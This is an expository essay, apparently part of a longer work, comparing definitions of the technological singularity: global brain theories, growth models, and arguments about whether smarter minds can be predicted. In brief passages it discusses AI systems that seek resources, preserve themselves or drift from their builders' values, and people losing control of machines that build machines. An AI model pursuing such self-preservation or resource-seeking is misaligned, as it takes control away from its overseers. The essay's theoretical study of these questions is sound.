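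### Goertzel and Heylighen on freedom

Unlike Heylighen, who thought the network would never be autonomous, Goertzel expected it to grow within a couple of decades into an intelligent system that was "largely autonomous". In an early essay on the "World Wide Brain", he compares the internet to the mind of a very young child that has not yet learned to tell itself apart from the outside world. The comparison gives a forecaster little help, because parents have seen other children grow up but nobody has seen another planet's network develop.

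In a 2011 interview published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel asked Heylighen whether joining a global brain would take away people's freedom. Heylighen answered that people would have as much freedom as they wanted. A search engine, for example, offers a ranked list, and a user can take the first result or scroll down as far as she likes.

Goertzel still objected. People can't be aware of everything that influences them, but he thought being influenced by a well-organised mind with intentions was different from being influenced by a fairly chaotic environment. People might feel just as free under such a mind's influence, because human minds are good at making up a story of their own freedom. Heylighen replied that the environment is less chaotic than it looks. Culture already determines which side of the road people drive on and how they greet each other,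 and nearly all of anyone's beliefs come from other people. He added that the global brain would at least record the information behind its suggestions, so people could examine them. Goertzel pointed out that Google keeps its ranking formulas secret and that few users would read them anyway. Heylighen agreed that commercial secrecy was a major obstacle.

Goertzel then noted that he and Heylighen had grown up before the network was so prominent, and that a society it dominated might produce fewer people inclined to question it. Such a society might offer more freedom to the few who wanted it while shaping nearly everyone else not to want it. He wasn't sure, because the internet had also helped eccentrics find each other, including speakers of Lojban, an artificial language based on logic.

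If he was right, knowing that a global brain will have humanity's values is of limited use, because the global brain will help determine those values. Suppose that 52% of its members prefer cities to the countryside. The network promotes whichever preference is ahead, and each month a tenth of the minority change their minds. After a year, only about 14% prefer the countryside. If 48% had preferred cities at the start, almost everyone would have ended up preferring the countryside. A forecaster with a poll accurate to within three points could predict that nearly everyone would come to agree, but not which preference they would share.

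Heylighen has an answer to this too. He designed his web-learning procedure to respond to the tastes of each community that uses a set of pages, rather than those of the general public. He expected it to help the smallest minorities find each other, from researchers in quantum gravity to "lovers of sweaty feet". Under that procedure, the countryside party would keep its 48%. The dispute is therefore partly about how people design the software, which a forecaster can study.

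### Superintelligence inside and outside the network

In the interview, Heylighen said he believed in the singularity as a near-term transition to a radically higher level of intelligence, in the form of a global brain. He did not believe in autonomous superintelligent computers or in a practically infinite speed of progress. He expected growth to follow an S-shaped curve, which accelerates, then rises steadily, then levels off. He suspected that the steady phase had begun around 2000, because people already felt overwhelmed by change, but he admitted that this was only his impression. His summary of his position does not mention unpredictability.

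Goertzel expected some AIs to stay integrated with people and the global brain, and to advance at a relatively modest pace because people can absorb only so much change. He expected others to leave the human world behind and advance "in a direction incomprehensible to legacy humans". He therefore treats incomprehensibility as an effect of superintelligence in the machines that leave, while the collective mind stays easier to follow because people are part of it.

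Heylighen doubted that a machine could become so intelligent without the network. In his view, intelligence arises only in constant interaction with a complex and changing environment, and a mind can solve more problems the more information it exchanges with its surroundings. He thought the best way to increase this exchange was to use every available sensor, which in practice meant billions of people with smartphones.

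In 2012 Heylighen turned this into a published reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had argued that AIs able to design better AIs could lead to an intelligence explosion, and had considered keeping them in a simulated world for safety. Heylighen argued that a mind confined this way would have too little contact with reality to become superhuman. He concluded that superhuman intelligence could emerge only in distributed form.

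AI systems have since grown very capable by learning from text that people wrote, which supports Heylighen's view that the data matter. But a system can work on its own after learning from the text. This year's computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures came from AI systems that did not rely on billions of people with smartphones to act as their senses. Mathematics is the easiest field for a mind cut off from the world, so these proofs don't show how far such a mind could get in medicine or politics.

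Goertzel later moved towards Heylighen's view. In *The Consciousness Explosion* he expects early AIs to interact with groups of people until a global brain emerges, and he thinks this network, rather than any individual AI, will become superintelligent and bring about the singularity. He also asks what it might be like to be a global brain and sets out to discuss its mind, which suggests he thinks something about it can be known.

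### The return to Eden

Heylighen's most detailed forecast is the paper he titled "Return to Eden?". In its abstract, Heylighen gives the global brain four powers that people have traditionally ascribed to God, in a practical version:

- Omniscience: it knows everything needed to solve people's problems.
- Omnipresence: it is available anywhere and at any time.
- Omnipotence: it can provide any product or service at negligible cost.
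- Omnibenevolence: it aims at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

He expected these powers to develop within a few decades and to bring back the peace and abundance of the Garden of Eden. He also listed dangers along the way. Failures could spread through a tightly connected world, "psychological parasites" could make people lose touch with reality, people could lose their abilities by living unnaturally passive lives, and rapid change could provoke a conservative backlash. He thought nobody could predict the exact impact of these disturbances, so he called for precautions such as a "global immune system".

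This forecast is strange because Heylighen had written six years earlier that people could not imagine the global brain. The two statements conflict less if they are about different things. He could be unable to imagine how the global brain thinks and still predict that it will deliver cheap food, much as an airline passenger knows where the plane will land without understanding the engines. The paper also reverses the usual view that the future is hidden, because it treats the outcome as clear and the path to it as uncertain. A Huffington Post writer (2014), impressed by the mechanisms in the paper, declared, "We can actually see the singularity."

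But omnibenevolence is a prediction about values, and it doesn't match Heylighen's prediction in 2000 that the global brain would serve each user's own goals. Suppose Viktor wants to gamble. A network that serves his goals will find him a game, but one that aims at the greatest happiness may hide the game from him. Heylighen had learned nothing about the global brain between the two forecasts that would explain the change. He seems to have predicted values he approves of, and his approval is weak evidence about what a network will do.

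*Dialogue 11.1* (2015) follows the paper in *The End of the Beginning* and discusses it. The opening speaker is probably Goertzel, who edited the book with his father and had argued along the same lines in 2011. The speaker praises Heylighen for showing that a benevolent global brain is plausible but says Heylighen hasn't shown that it is particularly likely. He worries about disaster scenarios in which individual AIs become superintelligent and dominant before the global brain has had time to flourish.

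The objection about probability is a good one. Heylighen extrapolates trends that would lead to Eden if nothing overtook them, so his forecast is only as good as his assumption that superintelligent machines won't come first. In a talk from the same year, he defended his "fundamentally optimistic" scenario as a counterweight to gloomy predictions, such as those about superintelligent robots. The need for a counterweight justifies publishing the scenario but gives no reason to believe it. Both men thought people could assign odds to the future of a collective mind.

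### Last's history of human transitions

Last applied Turchin's idea to human history and found three transitions so far. In each, people used a new way of handling information to gain control of a new source of energy.

| Transition | What people formed | Typical size | Energy | Information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | Bands and tribes | 100 to 250 people | Meat | Language |
| Farming | Chiefdoms and kingdoms | 1,000 people to tens of millions | Crops and livestock | Writing |
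| Industry | Nation-states | Whole continents at the largest | Fossil fuels | Printing |

Other great apes live in groups of 50 at most. The transitions also got faster, with hunting taking hundreds of thousands of years, farming thousands and industry centuries. Last sees signs of a fourth transition, in which the internet and renewable energy would support a "global village" with a global brain. He offers the theory as a way to model the next human system, so unpredictability plays almost no role in this paper.

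The pattern in the table rests on only three cases, and Last chose the categories after he knew the history. Still, a scholar in 1400 who had noticed the first two transitions could have predicted that some new medium and some new source of energy would one day support larger and faster-moving states. She would not have predicted that millions of people would be willing to die for a nation, since her contemporaries fought for a lord, a city or a faith, and nationalism as a mass loyalty came centuries later. The pattern predicts the size and technology of a new whole much better than it predicts what its members will value.

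Last has taken a much stronger line in philosophical writing, where he describes a technological singularity as an impossibility for thought, a level of existence that the human mind can't meaningfully grasp even in the abstract. He compares it with the origin of life and with the change from apes to people with language. This comes very close to defining the singularity by the failure of understanding. But he defines his own concept differently. According to P2P Foundation Wiki's *Global Brain Singularity*, it is a future stage of civilisation with "a qualitatively higher coherence of order", which makes the inability to grasp it an effect rather than the definition. Last (2020), in *Global Brain*, also suggests that it may bring more intelligence, cooperation and abundance, which nobody could suggest about something impossible to think about.

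### Many minds instead of one

The cell comparison assumes a single whole. Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum, who worked at the same institute as Last, instead describe a world of many interacting intelligences. Goertzel (2015) compared their thinking with Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's in a long review of the dangers of AI.

A world of many minds is hard to foresee even for someone who knows what each of them wants. Suppose two drivers arrive at opposite ends of a one-lane bridge. Both want to cross soon and neither wants a crash. An observer who knows this can be fairly sure that one driver will wait, but not which one. Bostrom's image of tracks, in which the values of one winner fix the future, does not help predict the outcome here because nobody wins outright. The uncertainty comes from the interaction, so it would remain even if the drivers were no cleverer than the observer.

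### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Schneider brings the idea up to date with today's AI companies, whose services she expects to join with their users in planetary networks that "evolve goals". Her Global Brain Argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting smarter until there is at least one "hyperintelligent" system. Such a system either beats people at everything or is a "savant", far ahead of people in some ways and behind them in others.
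2. At least one such system is a global brain. It is present across the internet on a global scale, adapts as a complex system does, and includes or cooperates with the leading apps and search engines.
3. People become nodes of this system by connecting to it, so that they both send it information and respond to what it sends back.
4. If all of this happens, the connected people are part of a global brain.

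She concludes that connected people become part of a global brain. She thinks the premise about hyperintelligence is already true because language models are savants, and she thinks social media have already turned people into nodes. Platforms collect users' data and show them emotionally charged material, which keeps them on the site and tends to strengthen their existing beliefs. She finds it hard to tell whether a global brain exists yet, because it could have hidden abilities, but in early 2025 she expected one within five to ten years.

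The argument establishes that people would belong to a global brain, but not that the brain would have goals of its own. For that, Schneider relies on what Chalmers calls weak emergence, in which a large-scale fact arises from small-scale rules but is unexpected given those rules. In the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, a live square stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and an empty square comes alive if exactly three are. Neither rule involves movement, but a pattern of five live squares called the glider travels across the grid, reappearing one square further along the diagonal every four turns.

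Schneider defines a global brain as, among other things, a complex adaptive system, and she includes emergence in her definition of such a system. Unpredictability is therefore part of what she means by a global brain, although she does not use it to define a singularity. This unpredictability is the weak form, since anyone can discover the glider by following the rules for four turns. To predict a global brain in the same way, a forecaster would have to simulate the companies, the software and the people.

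Her evidence that goals can emerge is weaker. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek and began stockpiling objects to gain an advantage, which she sees as a sign of power-seeking. The players' methods surprised people, but their goal was still to win the game. She also suggests that AI systems working towards almost anything may come to seek resources and preserve themselves. If so, a forecaster could already name two of a global brain's goals.

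Schneider adds that emergence involves a loss, which she calls "dissolvence". Cells that join a body lose the freedom to live as single organisms, and people who form a society lose some of the freedom they would have without one. She thinks this makes such systems harder to understand, but it can also make them easier to predict. Ten people who can each drive on the left or the right have 1,024 possible arrangements. Once a law makes them all drive on the same side, there are only two, so a newcomer who sees one car knows which side the other nine will use.

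She makes a better case for unpredictability when she writes about secrecy and boundaries. Different and often competing companies build the parts of the network, so nobody is responsible for how those parts behave together. She compares testing one chatbot at a time to studying a single bird to explain a flock. Several networks may use the same app, each for its own purposes, and governments may run systems on the same data in secret. Unlike a kidney cell, which belongs to only one body, a person may therefore be a node in several global brains without knowing how many there are or where any ends. People could model the whole they belong to only if they first found out what it is, and some of those who know have reasons not to tell them.

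### The nearest statements of the whole claim

None of these writers defines a singularity as the arrival of a collective mind whose goals and values its members can't foresee. The closest is Heylighen's page on the singularity at Principia Cybernetica Web, which he first wrote in 1997. Following Vinge, he considers a person and a computer working as a team, and calls the team superhuman once it can create an intelligence greater than its own. At that point, he writes, our understanding "must break down", because it rests on our experience of our own intelligence. His account includes a partly human mind and a failure of understanding, but it doesn't mention goals or values, and he warns readers not to take such models too literally.

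Laetus in Praesens' *Emerging Memetic Singularity in the Global Knowledge Society* (2009) lists the metasystem transition among ten varieties of singularity and applies the image of an event horizon to a whole society. This connects the collective to the limit of foresight, but the limit again applies to knowledge in general, not to what the collective will want.

Heylighen's reason for expecting understanding to break down is also open to doubt, because people don't learn about minds only from their own experience. When a swarm of honeybees needs a home, a few hundred scouts search for one. A scout that finds a good hole returns and dances to advertise it, and she dances longer for a better one, so more bees go to look at it. The swarm moves when enough scouts have gathered at one site. When biologists offered swarms four small boxes and one roomy one, the swarms usually chose the roomy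 one. Nobody knows what it is like to be a swarm, but someone who knows what bees look for and how they reach agreement can usually predict the choice, even though the scouts can't because most of them have seen only one of the boxes.

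## How growth and unpredictability come apart

A swarm of bees takes a few days to choose a home, but how long it takes doesn't affect whether someone who knows its habits can predict the choice. Writers on the singularity often failed to distinguish the speed of change from whether it can be foreseen. Bostrom distinguished the two on the 1998 email list, but most later writers start from a division Yudkowsky made in September 2007 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He sorted the debate into three schools of thought, each with a core claim and a bolder, "strong" claim.

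| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up and the recent past is a poor guide to how much is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so people can predict with fair precision when a technology will arrive |
| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Human brains have produced all progress so far, and once people improve on them the future will differ in kind | Only someone at least as smart as a superhuman mind could know what it would do, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable |
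| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can make minds smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence shoots up to superhuman levels |

The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict with a forecaster who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

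Suppose that machines match people in 2030 and that computing speed doubles every two years. On the smooth curve, the 34th doubling after that comes in 2098. In a 1996 argument, Yudkowsky instead assumed that each doubling takes two years of the designers' own time. If the designers run on the chips they design, the next doubling takes two calendar years, the one after takes one, then six months, and all 34 are over within four years. The two dates are 64 years apart, though both assume that each doubling takes two years of engineering work. Someone who held the strong Event Horizon claim would reject both dates, because nobody could know whether such machines would still want faster chips.

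The same objection applies to the Intelligence Explosion. Yudkowsky calls it a good bet that people with brain-computer interfaces would use their extra intelligence to design better interfaces. That is a prediction about what smarter minds will choose to do, so anyone who expects runaway growth in intelligence already accepts that smarter minds are not totally unpredictable.

A total loss of foresight after the singularity contradicts only dated forecasts for the time afterwards. Someone who expects that loss can still date the singularity itself, as Vinge did. By 2007, Vinge's own view no longer fitted the claim of total loss very well. Vinge's *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describes what lies beyond the singularity as only "less knowable/predictable than before", which is compatible with a curve drawn with wide margins.

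Yudkowsky also thought a definition should come with an argument. He rejected defining the singularity as the moment when technology develops fastest, because nothing seems to follow from reaching that moment. By this standard, unpredictability is the conclusion of the Event Horizon school's argument, and the premise is that smarter minds will take over driving progress. Yet he called the school's thesis the original meaning of "singularity".

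### Definitions with and without foresight

Two years later, Sandberg (2009) listed nine meanings of the term in *An overview of models of technological singularity*. He separated the prediction horizon from the "phase transition", a shift to a new form of organisation, where he put Turchin and Heylighen. He also listed infinite progress, but remarked that few people, if any, find it plausible. He then set the prediction horizon aside and worked on the meanings that involve growth.

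Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, also set aside the loose sense of the word, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. He chose a moderate sense over a strict one in which speed and intelligence become infinite. In the moderate sense, which is Good's explosion, each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one, whether or not anything becomes infinite. His argument, which does not address what goals the machines will have, uses three grades of machine. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He expects AI within centuries and each of the next two steps within decades, unless a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention stops them.

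In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers defined a singularity as a rapid increase to superintelligence. Greater-than-human intelligence alone, which Vinge had called the essence of the matter, does not meet this definition. Hanson had objected that intelligence would reach very high levels anyway, since average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture develops too. Chalmers replied that 300 years of rising scores would add only 90 points, and that cultural growth was too slow to do the rest in time. On his definition, a slow increase to the same level is not a singularity, although "rapid" is loose enough to include an increase that takes someone's whole career.

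Amnon Eden of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, tried to recombine the separate elements of a singularity. In an earlier book, he and his colleagues had defined a singularity by the accelerating growth of some quantity that leads to a discontinuity in human history, a definition the philosopher David Thorstad adopts in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. In *The Singularity Controversy*, Eden (2016) added superintelligence, which he had previously taken as implied, and argued that every careful account of a singularity in this century combines all three elements.

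Eden compares the discontinuity in his definition to the event horizon of a black hole, and says that people can no more foresee what follows a singularity than look inside the hole. Of these definitions, his comes closest to requiring unpredictability. It does not count a superintelligence as a singularity if it grew slowly or if people had foreseen its behaviour.

Eden's three parts do not fit everyone he wants to include. He lists Hanson among the writers who developed the concept, but the singularity in Hanson's 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, does not require superintelligence. Machines that do most mental work as well as people do would be enough.

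"Discontinuity" also covers two ideas, a turning point and a loss of foresight. The physicist Eric Chaisson accepts acceleration and superintelligence but thinks that, on a cosmic scale, the step need matter no more than earlier leaps in complexity. He is denying the turning point, but he could still believe that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will want. A turning point can also be foreseen, as when twelve European countries replaced their banknotes and coins on 1 January 2002, a date that had been known for years.

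### Outside and inside

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Marcus Hutter (2012), a computer scientist at the Australian National University, defines a singularity by growth, as an infinite change in an observable quantity within a finite time, and asks who would notice that growth. He imagines a society of software minds, perhaps copies of human ones, running on ever faster computers while ordinary people watch from outside.

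At first the outsiders can record what happens and play it back slowly. If the society runs a thousand times faster than they do, an hour's recording takes them six weeks to watch, and by then the insiders have lived through another 114 years. Eventually the recording equipment can't keep up, and the outsiders can measure only coarse quantities, such as thermodynamic ones. The insiders also have good reason to compress their data to save memory. Fully compressed data look like random noise, because any remaining pattern could be used to compress them further. Hutter suspects that a very advanced society might therefore look like noise, and he doubts that outsiders would recognise any intelligence in it.

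The outsiders would lose track of the insiders even if the insiders were copies of their own neighbours, with familiar hopes and quarrels. Hutter adds that if intelligence has an upper limit and people are already near it, outsiders could understand a slowed-down recording of the insiders for as long as their equipment lasted. He thinks people are probably not that close to the limit. If they are far below it, slowing the recording down will not be enough to make it understandable.

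If simulated minds and their surroundings all speed up equally, the minds may notice no change except that the outside world seems to slow down. If the acceleration is hyperbolic, they can live through an infinite amount of their own time in a finite amount of outside time. The extra computing power could instead go into adding inhabitants. Then no individual becomes more intelligent, though the society as a whole might, as a beehive seems more intelligent than a bee. Hutter isn't sure that it would, because he sees no clear link between how many individuals take part in a decision and how good the decision is.

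Kevin Kelly, an American writer on technology, reached a similar view of participants without using simulated worlds. He wrote *The Singularity Is Always Near* for The Technium in 2006 and reposted it twenty years later because he thought people were still under the same illusion. He argues that a neuron could not imagine a mind, but that a neuron watching a brain develop would see only a slow, smooth gathering of more neurons. He illustrates this with cavemen at a campfire, one of whom announces that they are all talking, in words, while the others wonder whether he is drunk. Kelly expects life to seem ordinary over the next hundred years while a new level of global organisation forms, and he expects people to recognise it only once they have the means to.

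Kelly describes a break that people can see only afterwards, from the new level, whereas a prediction horizon limits people who are looking ahead. The same event could have both. But Kelly goes too far when he says that nobody can see such a change while it happens. In 1829, while the industrial revolution was still under way in Britain, Thomas Carlyle called his own time the Age of Machinery.

### Four cases

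If speed and foresight are separate, we should be able to find a case for every combination of the two. In the table, "fast" means growth far above the previous trend.

| | People can foresee the goals | People cannot foresee the goals |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast growth** | Copies of human brains do most of the world's work | A machine designs its successor, twenty times over, and each copy of its values may go wrong |
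| **Slow growth** | The world economy from 1950 to 2003 | A global brain forms over a century |

The copied brains come from Hanson's article. Engineers would scan a human brain in enough detail to see every part of every nerve cell, model how each part turns input into output, and run the whole model on a computer. The first working copy might cost millions of dollars and the millionth a few thousand, and training would cost no more than a software update.

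Hanson estimates that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people hunted, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years or so since industry took over. Growth sped up about 250-fold in the first transition and 60-fold in the second. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months, and Hanson himself gives a week to a month. Yet he readily describes the workers in that economy, who would be copies of people. He expects them to fall in love, gossip, argue, commit crimes and have fun, as the originals did. He even predicts that investors would copy flexible, cooperative and productive people willing to live a hard and childless life.

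Hanson's forecast is most reliable for the early years, because investors would keep copying whichever minds worked best, and workers running at high speed could live through centuries of their own history within a few of our years. Hanson expects human nature to be flexible enough for this, but that flexibility also makes it harder to predict.

As an example of fast growth with unforeseeable goals, suppose that each machine passes its values to its successor intact 95% of the time. After twenty generations, the chance that the original values have survived every step is 36%, whether those generations take four years or four centuries. Speed still matters because it leaves people less time to check. If they could inspect each new machine and correct half the errors, the chance would rise to 60%. Fast growth therefore tends to make minds harder to foresee, which may be why people so easily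 confuse growth with unpredictability.

Hutter gives a reason to think that even a fast, uncontrolled process might end with foreseeable goals. He expects people to lose control once machines build machines, but he also expects competition to favour machines that seek computing resources. If one machine in a hundred seeks resources above all and therefore multiplies 10% faster than the rest in each round, such machines will make up over 99% of the population after a hundred rounds. A forecaster could predict the dominant goal without knowing what any of the builders intended. But Hutter limits this forecast to societies of free competitors, and says that a single mind, or a society regulated so tightly that it amounts to a collective mind, could be quite different and more peaceful.

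That exception is the global brain. Heylighen describes it as a nervous system for society as a whole and ties its arrival to accelerating growth, so the slow version in the table is a thought experiment, not his forecast. In it, people might hand over one kind of decision per decade, from shopping to lending to hiring, while the economy grows at an ordinary 3% a year. The network in the previous section turned a 52% majority into near-unanimity. If it won over a tenth of the minority every year instead of every month, it would take twelve times as long to reach the same result. Even with the extra time, a forecaster with a rough poll still couldn't tell which preference was going to win.

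A mind can also surprise people without accelerating. In one model that Sandberg reviews, human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If people are at 100 on some scale and machines start at zero and gain one point a year, the machines catch up in year 100. Because people are bad at telling apart levels of intelligence below their own, the machines would seem to make no progress for decades and then suddenly overtake them.

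Hanson looked at the economic historian Angus Maddison's figures for 1950 to 2003 and found fairly steady growth. No technology changed the growth rate much, despite the arrival of jet travel, the contraceptive pill and the personal computer. A forecaster in 1950 who assumed that people in 2003 would want health, money, status and children would have been right, though she would probably have overestimated how many children they wanted.

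Whether growth counts as fast depends on the standard used. Hanson calls the industrial revolution sudden, although it took a few centuries, because the farming economy before it needed 900 years to double. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, predicts what he calls a "slow takeoff" of AI, which ends in hyperbolic growth according to AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety. His takeoff is slow in the sense that it has no sudden jump.

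### Choosing a definition

Four questions separate the definitions in practice.

| Singularity as | Does it come with a date? | Does it depend on who observes it? | What would count against it? | Was the origin of language one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quantity that goes to infinity (Hutter) | Yes, from the curve | Yes, by their clock | The quantity falls below the curve | No |
| A jump in the growth rate (Hanson) | Roughly, from earlier jumps | Only by their clock | Growth stays at the old rate | Probably not |
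| An intelligence explosion (Chalmers) | No | Hardly | Smarter machines fail to build smarter ones | No |
| A failure of foresight (the Event Horizon school) | No | Yes, by what they know | Forecasts of the new minds beat guessing | Yes, for some writers |

Past growth is the easiest basis for dating a singularity, but the date is only as reliable as the pattern it relies on. Hanson notes that the hunting economy doubled nine times before farming replaced it, the farming economy doubled seven times, and the industrial economy had doubled ten times by 2008, which makes the next jump look overdue. When he instead compares the industrial era with the growth of animal brains, which doubled sixteen times, he gets a date of about 2075.

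Kelly objects to dates taken from exponential curves. If something doubles every ten years, the last ten years account for half the height of the chart whenever someone draws it, so the take-off always seems to be happening now. He is right that such a curve has no special point, and Kurzweil had to choose a threshold to get one. The objection doesn't apply to hyperbolic curves like von Foerster's, which have a fixed end date, even if it turns out to be wrong. The Event Horizon school has no curve, so it has to take its date from a forecast of when superhuman minds will arrive.

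Bostrom had complained that a definition by foresight depends on the observer. Hutter's virtual world suggests that a definition by growth does too. People outside that world see its activity speed up without limit, while the people inside, by their own clocks, see an ordinary rate of change. Anyone using a growth-based definition therefore has to say whose clock they mean. That is much easier to settle than whose knowledge they mean, because two people can compare clocks.

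Unpredictability takes more care to test. As the 1998 dispute showed, critics can test it only if it is a separate claim about the new minds, so their arrival needs its own definition, such as the first AI+ in Chalmers's sense. Before the arrival, forecasters list goals the new mind might have and give each a probability, and afterwards someone scores the forecasts. If the list has eight goals and a forecaster gave the right one 50%, the result favours her by four to one over someone who gave each goal 12.5%.

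This is only modest evidence, because the arrival of one mind gives only one result, and someone with no insight could have guessed it by luck. Many new minds would make a better test. The scoring also works only if people can tell afterwards what the mind wants. Outsiders who saw only noise would have no result to score, so they could neither predict the mind nor test the claim.

Language is the hardest case for choosing between definitions. In *We need a better word than "Singularity"* (2004), Brad Templeton, who published one of Vinge's novels in hypertext, counts it as a singularity of Vinge's kind because no amount of explaining could have made a human ancestor without speech understand the beauty of poetry. Yet language developed continuously, and nobody could point to the second when it became capable of Shakespeare. Templeton thinks there have been a few such singularities, and he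 would prefer an image like a blind corner, which a driver can't see around until she gets there. A reader, Brian Atkins, objected that if a self-improving machine took off in a matter of days, people could look back and identify the hours when it happened.

Hanson's growth-rate test gives the opposite result. He says the innovations behind farming and industry were far more powerful than fire or writing, which did not change the growth rate. Language probably arose during the two million years of hunting that he treats as a single era of steady growth.

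Templeton's answer also has a difficulty. Creatures without language had no expectations about the next ten thousand years, so poetry could not have upset them. They were unable to understand what was coming, but they had not lost any power to predict it. Vinge's slides have a similar problem. They compare the singularity with the printing press, farming, fire and the rise of humankind, and pick the last as perhaps the closest, but no earlier animal was in a position to forecast the rise of humankind.

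Vinge's requirement of a superhuman mind was meant to exclude ordinary revolutions, but it may not. The same slides describe humanity as a whole as already a greater-than-human source of wisdom. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, Shalizi (2010) lists among the marks of the industrial revolution the creation of vast, inhuman systems that process information and spread, namely markets and bureaucracies. He says these systems are not even intelligent in the way people experience intelligence, and he describes them as having a "drive" rather than an "agenda" or "purpose". Whether the industrial revolution meets Vinge's requirement depends on whether something with a drive but no purpose is a mind.

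## Predicting what a smarter mind achieves but not what it does

Someone who knows a mind's purpose can often predict what it will achieve without being able to predict what it will do. Yudkowsky built the most developed reply to strong unpredictability on this fact in 2008, ten years after he had believed in Powers beyond human reach. In *Belief in Intelligence*, a post on the site Read the Sequences, he asks what it means to believe that Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, plays better than "Mr. G", an ordinary grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their moves apart. To guess either man's next move, he would look for the best move he could find, so his guess would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of the result, and he puts more probability on final positions in which Kasparov has won.

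His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can't predict a single turn, but he is confident that they will arrive. Forecasters usually work forward from the present step by step, whereas Yudkowsky can predict the arrival without knowing where in the city the drive begins, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there and knows the roads.

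Chess ratings put numbers on this. In the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, a player with a rating d points above the opponent's has an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as half. An edge of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or 0.91, and an edge of 800 gives 1/1.01, or 0.99. Now suppose a spectator guesses each of the stronger player's moves correctly half the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting forty in a row right is 0.5⁴⁰, about one in a trillion (10¹²). Real guesses aren't independent, because some stretches of a game consist of forced replies that anyone can name, so the true chance is somewhat higher.

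On the surprise scale from Anna's lunch, a spectator who gives a 50% chance to each move the stronger player goes on to make gets one bit of surprise per move, or 40 bits over the player's 40 moves. If the players never draw, a win by a player rated 400 points higher brings only 0.14 bits.

According to *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that Yudkowsky helped to found, people become less sure of a program's exact actions and more sure of the outcome as the program surpasses them by a wider margin. The term for this combination is Vingean uncertainty, and the entry explicitly rejects the idea that people can know nothing about a smarter mind. One exception is a game as simple as noughts and crosses, where people already know the best moves, so nobody can play at a superhuman level and surprise them.

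### Why a surprising move is bad news

A reader of *Expected Creative Surprises*, a post Yudkowsky wrote a day earlier, pointed out that a player who moves at random has the same two properties. Anyone can predict that the player will lose without being able to predict the next move, and the opponent becomes more confident of winning as the moves get stranger.

So unpredictable moves with a predictable result aren't a sign of intelligence by themselves. A strong player differs in how a surprising move should change your forecast of the result. Arbital explains this with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match, and an imaginary program called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, you give every legal move a probability. RandomBlue draws its move at random from those probabilities, so your forecast of the next move is identical for both programs.

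When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, you should expect a worse result than you did before the move. The program scored that move above all the ones you had expected, so the move is probably stronger than it looks. When RandomBlue makes an unlikely move, you should expect to win sooner, because its random choice is probably a move you were right to rate low.

Suppose that on each turn you put 2% of your probability on moves that would lose the queen for nothing, because you can't rule out that Deep Blue has found a brilliant sacrifice. RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random according to your probabilities, gets through forty moves without making one of these blunders in only 45% of games. Deep Blue gives up its queen only when its search shows that it gains by doing so. A complete set of forecasts for single moves therefore doesn't determine your forecast of the result. With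 unlimited computing power you could work out the result from each position, but in practice you have to rely on a separate belief that Deep Blue steers the game towards a win.

### Vinge's Principle

Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones in any domain too complicated for perfect play. If you always knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play as well as Deep Blue by making that move yourself. Its programmers had to give up predicting its moves to build a program that plays better than they do.

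A reader asked whether someone could predict the program's moves by working through it on paper. In theory they could, but reproducing one second of the machine's work by hand would take years, as with the laptop's program in the 1998 dispute. The principle is about what people can foresee unaided and in time.

Anyone who has a chess program and a fast enough computer can run a second copy and see its move in advance, which nobody can do with a human opponent. But the forecaster learns the action only by letting a copy of the mind do the thinking, and the copy is a good guide only if it gets the same inputs as the original. Matching the inputs is easy in chess but very hard for a machine that deals with the outside world.

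The principle also applies to any mind that builds a smarter one, since the builder has to approve the design without knowing what its successor will do. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed that the builder should reason about all possible actions at once. Suppose a machine that runs a reactor designs its replacement. It can't list the replacement's actions, but it can require the replacement to prove, before each action, that the reactor will stay below 300 degrees. The builder then knows something about the result without knowing any of the actions. This works only if the builder can trust the replacement's proofs. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that no consistent proof system rich enough for arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. A machine therefore can't use its own rules to prove that a successor with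 the same rules will prove only true statements.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned similar reasoning into a proof by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then the person can make the same decisions.
3. So the person is as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the first step must be false.

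Yampolskiy intends this to hold even if people know the system's final goals.

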